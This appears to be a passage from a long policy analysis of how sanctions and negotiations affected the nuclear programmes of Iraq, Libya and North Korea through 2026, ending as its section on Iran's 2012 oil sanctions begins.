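Cortright and Lopez call the Iraqi sanctions a success. They cite estimates that the sanctions denied the government as much as $250 billion in oil revenue. Under the oil-for-food programme, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for civilian goods, $64.2 billion went into a UN-controlled account. Saddam obtained an estimated $10.1 billion through smuggling and kickbacks, but Cortright and Lopez argue that this was far too little to pay for large weapons programmes. Navies, police and intelligence services also intercepted weapons parts. American officials often took these seizures as proof that Iraq was still cheating, but the seizures also showed that the controls had blocked those attempts.

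There is strong evidence that sanctions constrained Iraq, but it is harder to show that they caused the original disarmament. Bombing had destroyed much of the nuclear programme, inspectors destroyed most of the declared weapons, and Saddam gave up the rest while fearing both another attack and continued sanctions. Duelfer's conclusion about Saddam's hopes supports the hawkish argument for keeping controls in place. But those controls did not require a full embargo, because Resolution 687 provided for an arms embargo and monitoring that could continue after Iraq regained its oil trade.

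Ordinary Iraqis suffered greatly under the policy. Before the war, Iraq had imported 70 per cent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals. The bombing then did much more damage to Iraqi infrastructure than American officials had expected or admitted, according to *The Gulf War's Afterlife* (2021), and contributed to an acute humanitarian crisis. Sanctions made it harder to repair the damage and pay for imports, so historians cannot neatly separate the effects of sanctions from those of the war.

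Saddam also prolonged the shortages. *Security Council permits limited oil sales by Iraq* records that the Council allowed limited sales in August 1991, with 30 per cent of the value of annual oil exports going to compensation for the invasion of Kuwait. Iraq refused. In April 1995 the Council offered the oil-for-food programme, initially worth up to $1 billion every ninety days, and Saddam refused that too. He accepted the programme only after Kamel's defection, and oil exports under it began in December 1996.

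The best-known figure for the harm sanctions did to Iraqis is half a million dead children, which came from a UNICEF survey published in 1999 and carried out with the Iraqi government in the areas Saddam controlled. The survey suggested that mortality among children under five there had risen from 56 per thousand births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. The figure is UNICEF's estimate of how many fewer children would have died if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s.

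In 2017 Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli of the London School of Economics compared these results with surveys from after Saddam's fall. The later surveys asked mothers about births and deaths in the same years and found no such rise. Dyson and Cetorelli concluded that the government had manipulated the 1999 data. Saddam had a motive, since evidence of dying children was his best argument for ending the sanctions.

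Although the estimate was false, Iraqi families still lost income, medicine and clean water under sanctions aimed at Saddam Hussein, who had ways to protect himself. The estimate also affected the negotiations, because sympathy for Iraqi civilians weakened international support for the sanctions.

### Libya's way out

Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had sought nuclear weapons since about 1970. The United States embargoed Libyan oil in 1982 and bombed Libya in April 1986 after an attack on a Berlin nightclub that killed American soldiers. Libyan terrorism continued, and on 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. American and British prosecutors charged two Libyan intelligence agents in 1991, and the UN imposed sanctions in 1992 after Gaddafi refused to hand them over.

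| | UN sanctions on Iraq | UN sanctions on Libya |
|---|---|---|
| Main condition for relief | Disarmament | Settlement of the Lockerbie case and an end to terrorism |
| Trade affected | Almost everything, including oil exports | Flights, arms, some oil equipment and funds abroad |
| How relief could start | The Council had to agree that disarmament was complete | From 1998, suspension once the suspects arrived for trial |

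Libya could therefore keep selling oil to Europe, and its people suffered much less than Iraq's. This difference limits what the comparison can show about the terms alone. Libya's economy did shrink by 30 per cent in 1993, but falling oil prices and Gaddafi's mismanagement also contributed.

The UN sanctions did not stop Libya's weapons programme and were not intended to. In 1995 Gaddafi's government decided to revive its nuclear work. It bought twenty complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more from the network of A. Q. Khan, the head of Pakistan's enrichment programme. Washington eventually linked its own sanctions to Libya's weapons.

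Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who "Won" Libya?*, trace the agreement to a compromise over Lockerbie. Support for the UN sanctions was fading among African and Arab governments, and in August 1998 the United States and Britain proposed a trial under Scottish law in the Netherlands. Gaddafi feared they would use the trial to undermine him, but the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, assured him in writing that they would not. The suspects arrived on 5 April 1999, and the Security Council suspended its sanctions.

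Secret talks between the United States, Britain and Libya began the next month. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, later wrote that Libya offered at the first meeting to end its weapons programmes. Washington put Lockerbie first because the victims' families insisted on it and because intelligence reports suggested no urgent weapons threat. The Americans suspended the talks in 2000 because they feared a leak during the presidential election campaign.

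Libya bought nuclear weapons technology after its 1999 offer, which doves cite as evidence that it was ready to disarm long before the invasion of Iraq. In September 2000 Libya received two advanced centrifuges, with 10,000 more on order, and in the winter of 2001–02 Khan supplied a bomb design. Gaddafi may have been seeking better terms, protecting himself in case a deal failed, or offering something he never meant to deliver. The purchases make it risky to assume he had decided to disarm when he made his first offer.

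Talks resumed in 2001, and in 2002 Britain raised the issue of Libya's weapons directly with Gaddafi. Prime Minister Tony Blair then wrote to him that a weapons deal would bring normal relations. By March 2003, according to British officials, the Libyans were ready for serious talks about disarming. In August they agreed to pay $2.7 billion to the families of the Lockerbie victims.

In October 2003 the United States and its allies stopped a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and found centrifuge parts from Khan's network on their way to Libya. American and British experts soon began visiting Libyan weapons sites. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and let inspectors check.

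### Removing the equipment

In January 2004 an American aircraft flew centrifuge parts, uranium compounds and missile guidance equipment from Libya to Tennessee. A ship took away more than 1,000 tons of additional equipment in March, and Russia took back highly enriched fuel from Libya's research reactor. Libya signed an Additional Protocol, so the IAEA could look beyond the sites the country had declared. Libyan workers also crushed more than 3,000 unfilled chemical bombs while chemical weapons inspectors watched.

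Shipping Libya's centrifuges to Tennessee made the nuclear limit much easier to verify than a freeze would have been, because inspectors did not have to keep monitoring them. Libya also could not restart them after a dispute. Its chemical declaration was incomplete. After Gaddafi's fall, the new authorities reported mustard gas and artillery shells that his government had hidden. The breach had gone undetected for eight years in a case widely regarded as a model of disarmament.

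### What persuaded Gaddafi

Saddam's capture explains little about Gaddafi's decision, although Vice President Cheney stressed that Gaddafi announced it just afterwards. By the time American troops captured Saddam, six days before the announcement, foreign experts had already been inside Libyan weapons sites. The invasion in March 2003 is a more plausible explanation. It coincided with Libya's move to serious talks about weapons, and an American official told Jentleson and Whytock that it had a "demonstration effect". But they point out that the war also tied down American forces and angered other countries, which could have made an attack on Libya less likely.

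Sanctions affected Libya most through its oil industry. Libya's fields relied on American equipment, and the head of its national oil company said in 1999 that his staff were searching junkyards for parts to recondition. Yet oil revenue roughly doubled between 1998 and the early 2000s, so the general economic pressure was easing when Gaddafi disarmed. Jentleson and Whytock think that the investment Libya was missing, and the officials who wanted it, influenced his decision more than economic hardship did at that stage.

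Cortright and Lopez treat the seizure of the *BBC China* as the immediate trigger. Libyan officials could no longer play down the programme once its parts were in an Italian port. Kamel's defection had a similar effect on Saddam, since both governments admitted more after learning what their opponents knew. Iraq's admissions led to further demands, whereas Libya had already been offered specific benefits in return.

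Jentleson and Whytock explain the outcome with three requirements for what they call coercive diplomacy. The demands must be proportionate to the means, and in particular must stop short of removing the government. The two sides must exchange benefits for concessions, so that the target can count on the benefits if it makes the concessions but can't get them otherwise. The threat of consequences for refusing must be credible.

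In the 1980s Washington made credible threats but wanted Gaddafi gone and offered him nothing. In the 1990s it reduced its demands and won UN support, but still refused to negotiate. After 1999 it met all three requirements by combining credible threats with limited demands and an offer in return. The Libyans asked repeatedly, including just before the final agreement, for assurances that the aim was to change their policy rather than their government. Britain helped to keep John Bolton, an American official who favoured a harder line, off the negotiating team.

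This account persuasively explains why Gaddafi dared to accept, but it doesn't show how much each requirement contributed, because conditions inside Libya changed at the same time. Islamist rebels had become a serious danger to Gaddafi in the 1990s, and his officials disagreed about whether to open the economy. Jentleson and Whytock include these conditions in their explanation, which makes it more realistic but harder to test on one country.

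The contrast with Iraq gives some support to the view that demands must be proportionate. Iraq faced heavier sanctions and more bombing than Libya, so the pressure was certainly credible, but Washington would not tell Saddam that compliance would end it. *Assessing the Net Effects of Sanctions on the Proliferation of Weapons* (Alexander, 2012) compares Iraq, Libya and South Africa, and concludes that threats of regime change discourage leaders from giving up weapons, especially when Congress attaches further conditions to the sanctions.

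### The lesson of 2011

In February 2011 Libyans rose up against Gaddafi. The following month the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and American, British and French forces began bombing. NATO soon took over the campaign, and rebels killed Gaddafi in October. Chivvis, in *Toppling Qaddafi*, counts some 6,000 targets and more than 26,000 flights, and calls the meaning of the UN mandate a central controversy of the war. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* argues that NATO aimed mainly to overthrow Gaddafi, even if this did Libyans more harm.

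Western leaders could say that they were responding to an uprising and had never promised to protect Gaddafi from his own people. He had also enjoyed more than seven years of trade and diplomatic recognition. But he had repeatedly sought assurance that the West would not try to remove him, and two of the governments that gave it later helped to remove him.

Within days of the first air strikes, a North Korean foreign ministry spokesman said that the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming with promises of security and better relations, and had then attacked it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that Gaddafi had packed up his nuclear equipment and shipped it to the West, and invited his audience to compare Libya's position with Iran's.

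North Korea and Iran were defending nuclear programmes that they already had when NATO bombed Libya in 2011. North Korea had tested weapons in 2006 and 2009, and Iran had been enriching uranium for years, so events in Libya cannot explain why either programme started. It is also unclear whether keeping his own programme would have saved Gaddafi. In 2003 he had centrifuge parts and a bomb design but was not enriching uranium, and American intelligence later decided that its estimate of a Libyan warhead by 2007 had overstated his progress.

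Even so, the argument in the statements is sound from a ruler's point of view. A bomb might have made NATO hesitate, and by 2011 Gaddafi had nothing left to withhold. His example makes complete dismantlement especially hard for other rulers to accept. Iran agreed to limits in 2015, but the deal let it keep thousands of centrifuges.

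## North Korea: frozen by agreement, then armed under sanctions

North Korea stopped producing plutonium for eight years under an agreement with the United States. After the agreement broke down, it built about 60 nuclear warheads, by most outside estimates, while under some of the heaviest sanctions the UN has imposed. Doves blame American governments for walking away from imperfect deals, while hawks blame North Korea, which they think never meant to keep any of them.

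### The freeze at Yongbyon

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let IAEA inspectors in until 1992. Their samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, and in 1993 it refused them access to two suspected waste sites. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon. The rods held enough plutonium for several bombs. While the United States was pressing for sanctions and considering an air strike, former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang and agreed the outline of a freeze with Kim Il Sung, the country's founder.

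The two governments signed the Agreed Framework that October. North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor and a partly finished reprocessing plant, and to stop building two larger reactors at Yongbyon and Taechon, according to KEDO, the international consortium set up to carry out the American side of the deal. NTI reports that in return North Korea would get two light-water power reactors by 2003 and formal assurances against the threat or use of American nuclear weapons. To replace the lost energy, it would also get 150,000 tons of heavy fuel oil by October 1995 and 500,000 tons a year after that. The *Agreed Framework* (1994) required the oil deliveries to start within three months.

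A light-water reactor also produces plutonium, but it needs enriched fuel that North Korea would have had to import, and diverting its fuel is easier to notice. The two reactors were too large for North Korea's fragmented power grid. North Korean officials told the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker that they valued the reactors as a sign of commitment, because the United States and its allies would have had to supply fuel and services for decades.

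IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to watch the frozen plants, and American technicians packed the fuel rods into sealed canisters. The inspectors could confirm that these plants produced no plutonium, but they could not establish how much North Korea had separated before 1992, because the agreement put off that question until construction of the first power reactor was well advanced. Sigal and von Hippel (2023), in a review of Hecker's book *Hinge Points*, point out that the two unfinished reactors could have raised plutonium production fifty-fold. North Korea never resumed work on them, even after the agreement collapsed.

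American intelligence also suspected a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After the United States promised food aid, North Korea let American experts visit in 1999, and they found empty tunnels.

The benefits came slowly. Congress was reluctant to pay for the oil, some of which arrived late, and the United States kept most of its sanctions until 2000. After North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, Japan responded by delaying its share of the money for the reactors. KEDO poured the first concrete for a reactor building in August 2002, when both reactors should have been nearly finished. These delays gave North Korea reason to lower its estimate of r, the term in the compliance inequality for the chance that the promised benefits would arrive and last.

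### How the freeze ended

In October 2002 James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, told officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew they had a secret programme to enrich uranium. The Americans thought the North Koreans admitted it, though North Korea later denied having done so. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote that A. Q. Khan had supplied North Korea with nearly two dozen centrifuges. The programme therefore existed, but it was much less certain how far it had got by 2002.

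KEDO suspended the oil shipments in November. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and ordered the inspectors to leave, and in January 2003 it announced that it was withdrawing from the NPT. It then restarted the reactor and reprocessed the 8,000 fuel rods. In January 2004 it showed Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a jar containing some of the plutonium.

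The United States had little support for a harder line. The Congressional Research Service (2003) noted that China, Russia and South Korea criticised the Bush administration for refusing to negotiate directly and opposed both sanctions and force. President Bush offered a written multilateral security assurance that October, after North Korea had recovered the plutonium.

### The Six-Party Talks

From August 2003, China hosted talks with North Korea, the United States, South Korea, Japan and Russia. In June 2005 the Congressional Research Service (2005) judged that the talks appeared to have collapsed, but on 19 September the six governments issued a joint statement. In it, North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes and return to the NPT, and the United States said it had no intention of attacking North Korea. The other five governments agreed to discuss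 a light-water reactor for North Korea "at an appropriate time", but Washington and Pyongyang immediately disagreed about when that would be.

Four days before the statement, the US Treasury had named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern. Macau's authorities froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts, and banks elsewhere began turning away North Korean business for fear of losing access to the American financial system. North Korea stayed away from the talks for more than a year. In October 2006 it tested its first nuclear device, which yielded less than expected, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions.

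The United States then resumed negotiations and arranged for North Korea to get the $25 million back. The money arrived in June 2007, and in July North Korea shut down the Yongbyon plants and readmitted inspectors. The bank freeze had evidently hurt North Korea, so hawks can reasonably cite it as effective pressure. But North Korea accepted a limit only once the United States was willing to lift the freeze, and by then it had carried out a nuclear test.

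In 2007 North Korea agreed to disable the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the fuel factory, and to declare its nuclear activities, in return for up to a million tons of fuel oil or equivalent aid. Disabling the facilities meant removing equipment and unloading fuel so that restarting would take months. By mid-2008 North Korea had completed eight of the eleven agreed steps and blown up the reactor's cooling tower.

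North Korea declared less than 40 kg of plutonium. The United States wanted to take samples at Yongbyon to check the figure, and it suspected enrichment work that the declaration did not describe. In September 2007 Israel had bombed a reactor in Syria that North Korea had helped to build. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice acknowledged in June 2008 that the United States had moved verification forward from a later phase of the process. North Korea would not agree to sampling in a written protocol, and the talks broke down that December. Without sampling, other governments could see that the known plants had stopped but could not tell how much plutonium North Korea had hidden.

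Soon after President Obama took office, Hecker visited Pyongyang and concluded that its leaders planned to launch a satellite, expecting the Security Council to condemn it, and then use the condemnation to justify another nuclear test. In April 2009 North Korea launched the rocket and expelled the inspectors, who have not returned. It conducted its second nuclear test in May.

### From Leap Day to Hanoi

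In November 2010 North Korea showed Hecker a working enrichment plant at Yongbyon with about 2,000 centrifuges. Sigal and von Hippel conclude that bombing the plutonium reactor could no longer stop the programme, since North Korea could enrich uranium at sites nobody had found.

The next deal covered enrichment as well as plutonium. On 29 February 2012, the United States and North Korea announced that North Korea would stop enriching uranium and producing plutonium at Yongbyon, readmit inspectors, and suspend nuclear and long-range missile tests. The United States would provide 240,000 tons of food aid. The two governments issued separate statements, and neither mentioned satellites. Sixteen days later, North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite. American negotiators said they had warned that a launch would end the deal, because the rocket uses the same technology as a long-range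 missile. The launch failed in April, and the United States cancelled the food aid.

Between January 2016 and September 2017 North Korea carried out three more nuclear tests. According to Hecker and Serbin's *Hinge Points*, the last had a yield of 200 to 250 kilotons, about fifteen times that of the Hiroshima bomb. In November 2017 North Korea launched a missile that could reach all of the United States.

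The Security Council responded with much broader sanctions. By the end of 2017 it had banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, capped the country's refined oil imports at 500,000 barrels a year, and ordered other states to send North Korean workers home. President Trump called his policy "maximum pressure", meaning broad sanctions that would continue until North Korea accepted far-reaching demands.

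Kim Jong Un, Kim Il Sung's grandson, suspended nuclear and long-range missile tests in 2018 and met Trump in Singapore that June. Kim had just announced that his nuclear force was complete, so he had less need to test, though hawks credit the sanctions for both steps. The two leaders promised to work towards better relations and the "complete denuclearization" of the Korean peninsula, and Trump suspended large military exercises with South Korea. Progress then stalled. *Key Takeaways from 2018 update of North Korea nuclear history study* (Hecker, Carlin and Serbin, 2019) attributes this partly to the United States insisting on denuclearisation without easing its sanctions to match.

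Accounts of the second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, differ about how much each side asked for. North Korea's foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, said his government had offered to dismantle all plutonium and uranium production at Yongbyon in front of American experts, and to commit in writing to a permanent halt to nuclear and long-range missile tests. In return it wanted the UN to lift the civilian trade restrictions in five resolutions from 2016 and 2017. Trump said North Korea wanted all the sanctions lifted. Ri's description was legally more accurate, but those five resolutions contained most of the sanctions that hurt the economy.

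A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint describes the American position as a freeze of the nuclear and missile programmes, followed by a road map to full disarmament. Sigal and von Hippel describe a harsher demand that North Korea verifiably eliminate all nuclear activities and long-range missiles before receiving any significant relief. In *Missed Opportunities With North Korea*, Squassoni (2023) attributes the breakdown to disagreement over which facilities counted as part of Yongbyon.

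North Korea's offer to close Yongbyon would have shut down its only known source of plutonium and an enrichment plant, but it left out an enrichment site at Kangson and the existing warheads. Lifting most of the economic sanctions in exchange would have left the United States with much less to offer for the rest. That was a serious objection to Kim's terms, but the Americans could have proposed less sanctions relief for Yongbyon instead of asking North Korea to give up much more.

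### Hecker's hinge points

Hecker calls the decisions that ended these deals "hinge points", at which Washington failed to weigh the technical risk of walking away. Squassoni lists the end of the Agreed Framework in 2002, the undermining of the September 2005 statement, the abandonment of the Leap Day deal, the failure in January 2015 to take up a proposed moratorium on nuclear tests, and the Hanoi summit. Hecker says all three Kims pursued diplomacy and nuclear weapons together, so that either could protect them if the other failed, while Washington insisted that they choose one.

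Hawks reply that North Korea took the benefits, cheated, and used the talks to gain time. President Obama, whose officials negotiated the Leap Day deal, described a "cycle of provocation, extortion and reward". Hecker, Carlin and Serbin (2022) offer one way to compare the two accounts. Their chart grades diplomacy, plutonium, enrichment and weapons work for each year from 1992. The grades are their own judgements, so the dates of the underlying work are better evidence.

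| Period | Policy | Plutonium | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2002 | Agreed Framework | Frozen, with inspectors present | Secret purchases and research |
| 2003–mid-2007 | Talks without a freeze, then the first UN sanctions | Reprocessing resumed; first test in 2006 | Continued in secret |
| Mid-2007–April 2009 | Shutdown and disablement | Halted, with inspectors present | Unmonitored |
| 2009–2017 | Sanctions; Leap Day deal never carried out | Reprocessing in 2009; reactor restarted in 2013 | Plant with 2,000 centrifuges shown in 2010, later enlarged |
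| 2018–February 2019 | Summits and suspended tests | No agreed limit | No agreed limit |
| Since Hanoi | Sanctions without a deal | Reactor restarted in 2021 after a pause | Expansion at several sites |

Plutonium production at Yongbyon stopped during both periods when North Korea was receiving benefits and inspectors were present, and it resumed within months of each breakdown, which supports Hecker's view. The timing of the enrichment work supports the hawks, however. North Korea bought centrifuges while it was receiving American oil, and the plant it unveiled in 2010 was so advanced that the country had probably worked on the technology throughout the disablement of 2007–08. The Agreed Framework required North Korea to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants, so pursuing enrichment was cheating even though the freeze itself covered only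 plutonium.

Hecker's case is strongest for 2002. By cutting off the oil, the United States gave up a working limit on plutonium without stopping the enrichment it objected to. North Korea had enough plutonium for several bombs within a year, while outsiders first saw an enrichment plant in 2010. The United States could have kept the inspectors at Yongbyon while it argued, and made further oil deliveries conditional on access to the enrichment work. Those conditions would have addressed the hawkish objection that continuing the oil would reward cheating and encourage more of it.

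The Leap Day deal is harder to judge. It would have put inspectors inside the enrichment plant at Yongbyon, and the launch that ended it failed, so North Korea's technical gain was small compared with what the United States lost. Yet Kim Jong Un announced the launch barely two weeks after the deal, and an American president could reasonably doubt that he would keep the rest of it. In 2015 North Korea proposed suspending nuclear tests if the United States suspended military exercises with South Korea, which Trump did three years later. The proposal would not have limited production, but North Korea learned a great deal from the three tests that followed.

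Hecker and Serbin concede that Pyongyang sometimes accelerated its nuclear work before diplomacy had time to succeed. They also say that failures in the laboratory or on the test range may have made North Korea turn to diplomacy to buy time. This weakens the inference from the table, because a slowdown in the programme could sometimes have led to talks rather than resulted from them. But technical failure does not explain the 1994 freeze well, since North Korea gave up two large reactors it was building.

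During the Obama years, Washington relied mainly on sanctions and "strategic patience". Sigal and von Hippel quote Hecker's tally that North Korea went from perhaps five bombs' worth of plutonium to material for about twenty-five weapons in that period. This growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that sanctions without a deal were the safer choice, and it is consistent with Miller's finding that sanctions seldom stop a programme already under way.

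### How enforcement weakened

Sanctions on North Korea have always depended on China, which accounts for more than 90 per cent of North Korea's recorded trade. China voted for the sanctions of 2016 and 2017 and at first enforced them seriously. Its recorded imports from North Korea fell by nearly nine-tenths in 2018. But smugglers moved coal and oil between ships at sea. After the Hanoi summit, China and Russia argued for lifting some of the sanctions, and in May 2022 they vetoed new sanctions, although North Korea had resumed testing intercontinental missiles.

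North Korea then showed how much hardship its government could survive. It closed its borders to keep out Covid-19, and its trade with China fell from about $5 billion in 2017 to about $0.3 billion in 2021. It offered no nuclear concessions. The border closure is an imperfect comparison with sanctions because Kim could end it whenever he chose, but the government's survival makes it hard to believe that slightly better enforcement of sanctions would have forced him to disarm.

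Cryptocurrency theft gave Kim Jong Un another source of money. UN investigators looked into 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. That was more than half the value of North Korea's exports in 2016, before the heaviest trade sanctions, although the thieves lose some of the money in laundering it. Customs officers and naval patrols cannot intercept such transfers, and the stolen money lowers c, the cost of continued sanctions to the leadership.

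Russia's war in Ukraine helped North Korea more. From 2022 North Korea sold Russia shells and rockets, and later ballistic missiles. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that had monitored the sanctions since 2009, and China abstained. The panel had named the ships, companies and banks involved in evasion. The sanctions remained legally binding, but the Security Council no longer had its own investigators to identify who was breaking them. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a replacement team that October, but it lacks the Council's authority.

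Vladimir Putin and Kim signed a mutual defence treaty in June 2024, and North Korean troops went to fight for Russia later that year. Russia would now buy North Korea's weapons, supply it with fuel and technology, and block further UN sanctions, without asking it to disarm. American inducements therefore had to compete with this support.

China is also drawing closer to Kim. During Kim's state visit to Beijing on 1 December 2026, Xi Jinping called for more cross-border infrastructure and trade, according to Xinhua's *Xi Holds Talks with Kim* (2026). Tiền Phong's *Báo Triều Tiên đưa tin đậm nét chuyến thăm Trung Quốc* (2026) notes that neither country's state media mentioned the nuclear programme.

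### The arsenal in 2026

The Federation of American Scientists estimated in March 2026 that North Korea had about 60 warheads (Davenport, 2026, *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute also puts the total at 60, compared with 20 to 30 in early 2019, and thinks North Korea has material for at least 30 more (Aktuálně.cz, *Trump zvažoval nečekané ústupky. Kim mu ani nezvedl telefon*). IAEA head Rafael Grossi spoke more cautiously in April of "a few dozen warheads" (Euronews, 2026). None of them can count the weapons, so their figures rest largely on estimates of how much plutonium and enriched uranium North Korea has made.

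In June Kim visited a new enrichment plant, which the IAEA identified as a building at Yongbyon. The plant can hold up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, according to ExchangeMonitor (2026). The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that by November the IAEA had also seen an extension to the older Yongbyon plant.

VERTIC, a British organisation that studies verification, estimates that the plants at Yongbyon and Kangson can now produce about 375 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). At 90 per cent enrichment, that contains roughly 338 kg of uranium-235, or 13 to 14 significant quantities. The old reactor contributes far less. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North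 Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) puts the latest batch of plutonium at 4 to 6 kg, less than one significant quantity. The Bush administration was right in 2002 that enrichment would become the larger danger, but abandoning the freeze did nothing to prevent it.

### The approaches to Kim

Trump tried to phone Kim in 2025 and got no answer, according to a Wall Street Journal report published in Mint. White House officials then had people wait outside North Korea's UN mission in New York and press a letter into a diplomat's hand. The diplomat later tossed it, unopened, in front of an American representative at a UN meeting.

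Trump tried again in 2026. In August he ordered a reduction in the annual military exercise with South Korea, which he called a hostile signal to the North (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Says Kim Jong Un "May Come" To China*). Osgood's graduated reciprocation begins with a similar small unilateral step, but North Korea did not respond by limiting its nuclear work. In November Trump said he might meet Kim during a summit in Shenzhen. People familiar with the discussions told the Wall Street Journal that the two governments explored a last-minute meeting, but Kim set conditions that the United States could not accept. An administration official denied that anyone had tried to arrange a meeting.

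The conditions are not public, but the main one was probably recognition as a nuclear power. Kurt Campbell, a former deputy secretary of state, said he understood that Kim would consider a summit only if the United States granted this recognition, which he thought almost impossible for Trump to accept (The Korea Times, *N. Korea's nuclear power recognition demand could hinder prospects for Trump-Kim summit*). Experts cited in The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) say that Kim wants recognition so that he can demand an end to UN sanctions.

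Days after Trump left Asia, Kim toured plants that make nuclear material and called for more weapons, according to PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026). Park's *Kim-Trump talks remain possible, top envoy to US says* (2026) reported that on 4 December South Korea's ambassador in Washington said talks remained possible, but North Korea had not responded.

### Caps instead of disarmament

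The United States still officially seeks the "complete denuclearization" of North Korea, an aim it repeated with Japan and South Korea to the IAEA's board in the *Trilateral Statement* (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, 2026). Privately, American officials have considered asking for less, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Mint. They would seek caps on nuclear and missile tests in return for formally ending the Korean War, opening liaison offices, and issuing a statement that neither recognised North Korea as a nuclear power nor called for it to dismantle its programme.

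Other countries could verify caps on nuclear and missile tests from outside North Korea. Seismic stations detect nuclear explosions, and radars and satellites detect missile launches, so North Korea would not have to admit inspectors it might suspect of choosing targets for an attack. A cap on missile tests would also restrict testing that Kim still wants to do. For example, North Korea has not yet proved in a full flight test that its newest long-range missile, the Hwasong-20, works as claimed.

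A cap on nuclear tests alone would be worth less. North Korea has not carried out one since 2017, so it would be rewarded for restraint it already practises, and it could keep adding warheads of designs it has tested. South Koreans have a further objection. *Trump floats Kim summit in China* (Park, 2026) reports experts' warnings that an arms control deal could ease sanctions while leaving North Korea with the short-range missiles that threaten South Korea. Such a deal would make Americans safer but might make South Koreans doubt the alliance.

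Limiting the production of plutonium and enriched uranium would slow the arsenal's growth, and Hecker and his colleagues made it one of their first objectives, alongside bans on tests and nuclear exports. Verifying the limit would require inspectors at every enrichment plant. South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that the North had four, but outsiders could not be sure of finding any others. Closing only the known plants would still reduce output, but the United States should offer fewer concessions for that than for closing all of them.

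Kim may refuse even caps on his weapons. Edward Howell, an Oxford specialist on North Korea, said in *Trump touts Kim Jong-un meeting as he departs for Asia* (Cole, 2026) that Pyongyang might agree to talk only if it did not have to make nuclear concessions. Kim's government has cited the precedent of Libya since 2011 as a reason to keep its weapons. Caps are easier for him to accept than disarmament because they would leave him a deterrent if the United States broke its promises.

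Sanctions relief also carries an unusual risk for the United States. If the Security Council lifted its sanctions and North Korea then cheated, Russia could veto their return. Liaison offices and smaller military exercises would be safer first concessions, because Washington could reverse them on its own, but they may be worth little to Kim while Russia is paying him for shells. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea has nevertheless urged Trump to take a phased approach leading eventually to denuclearisation.

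## Iran to 2018: sanctions, talks and the nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed to remove about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, give up nearly all its enriched uranium and let inspectors into its enrichment plants daily. In return, the United States, the European Union and the UN agreed to lift most of their sanctions over the nuclear programme. Unlike North Korea, Iran had not built a bomb, and the deal let it keep enriching uranium. People still disagree about whether sanctions forced Iran to bargain or a deal became possible only once the United States stopped demanding an end to enrichment.

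### A suspension that lapsed

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was hiding nuclear work. Boylan's *Moving Beyond Coercive Diplomacy* reports that the IAEA then uncovered 18 years of secret experiments. A. Q. Khan's network had supplied Iran with centrifuge technology. Britain, France and Germany offered economic benefits, and in October 2003, seven months after the invasion of Iraq, Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and apply the Additional Protocol.

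By the following summer Iran was making centrifuge parts again. A second agreement in November 2004 stopped this too, while the two sides discussed a permanent settlement. In 2005 Iran proposed starting with about 3,000 centrifuges under inspection and expanding later. The Europeans, with American backing, wanted it to give up enrichment for good. Iran resumed converting uranium that August and enriching it early in 2006, and it stopped applying the Protocol.

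The suspension had lasted about two years, with gaps, before the UN imposed any sanctions. One explanation Boylan cites for its failure is that Iran most wanted security against an American attack, which the Europeans could not provide.

The UN Security Council demanded in July 2006 that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, and imposed sanctions that December. These and further sanctions in 2007 and 2008 restricted nuclear trade, arms transfers and travel, and froze the assets of people and companies involved in the nuclear programme. Russia and China kept these penalties mild. In June 2010 the Council also banned sales of most heavy weapons to Iran and told it to stop work on missiles that could carry nuclear warheads.

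### Oil exports fell while centrifuges multiplied

The sanctions of 2012 were much harsher. The United States threatened to cut foreign banks off from its financial system if they handled oil payments for Iran's central bank, though it exempted countries that reduced their purchases. The European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and, in July, banned European insurers from covering tankers that carried it.

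Those insurers covered about 95 per cent of the world's tankers, according to *Iran's oil exports not expected to increase significantly despite recent negotiations* (2013) by the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. The ban therefore also hit Asian buyers. Exports fell below a million barrels a day that month, then partly recovered when Asian governments provided their own guarantees for the ships. Iran's revenue from oil and gas exports fell from $118 billion in the year to March 2012 to $63 billion the next year and $56 billion the year after, according to IMF figures cited by the EIA (2014).

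Iran was installing centrifuges faster than ever during the same period.

| | Crude oil exports, barrels a day | Centrifuges installed |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2.5 million | About 8,000 at Natanz, the main plant (October) |
| 2012 | 1.5 million | About 13,000 (November) |
| 2013 | 1.1 million (January–September) | About 19,500 (November) |

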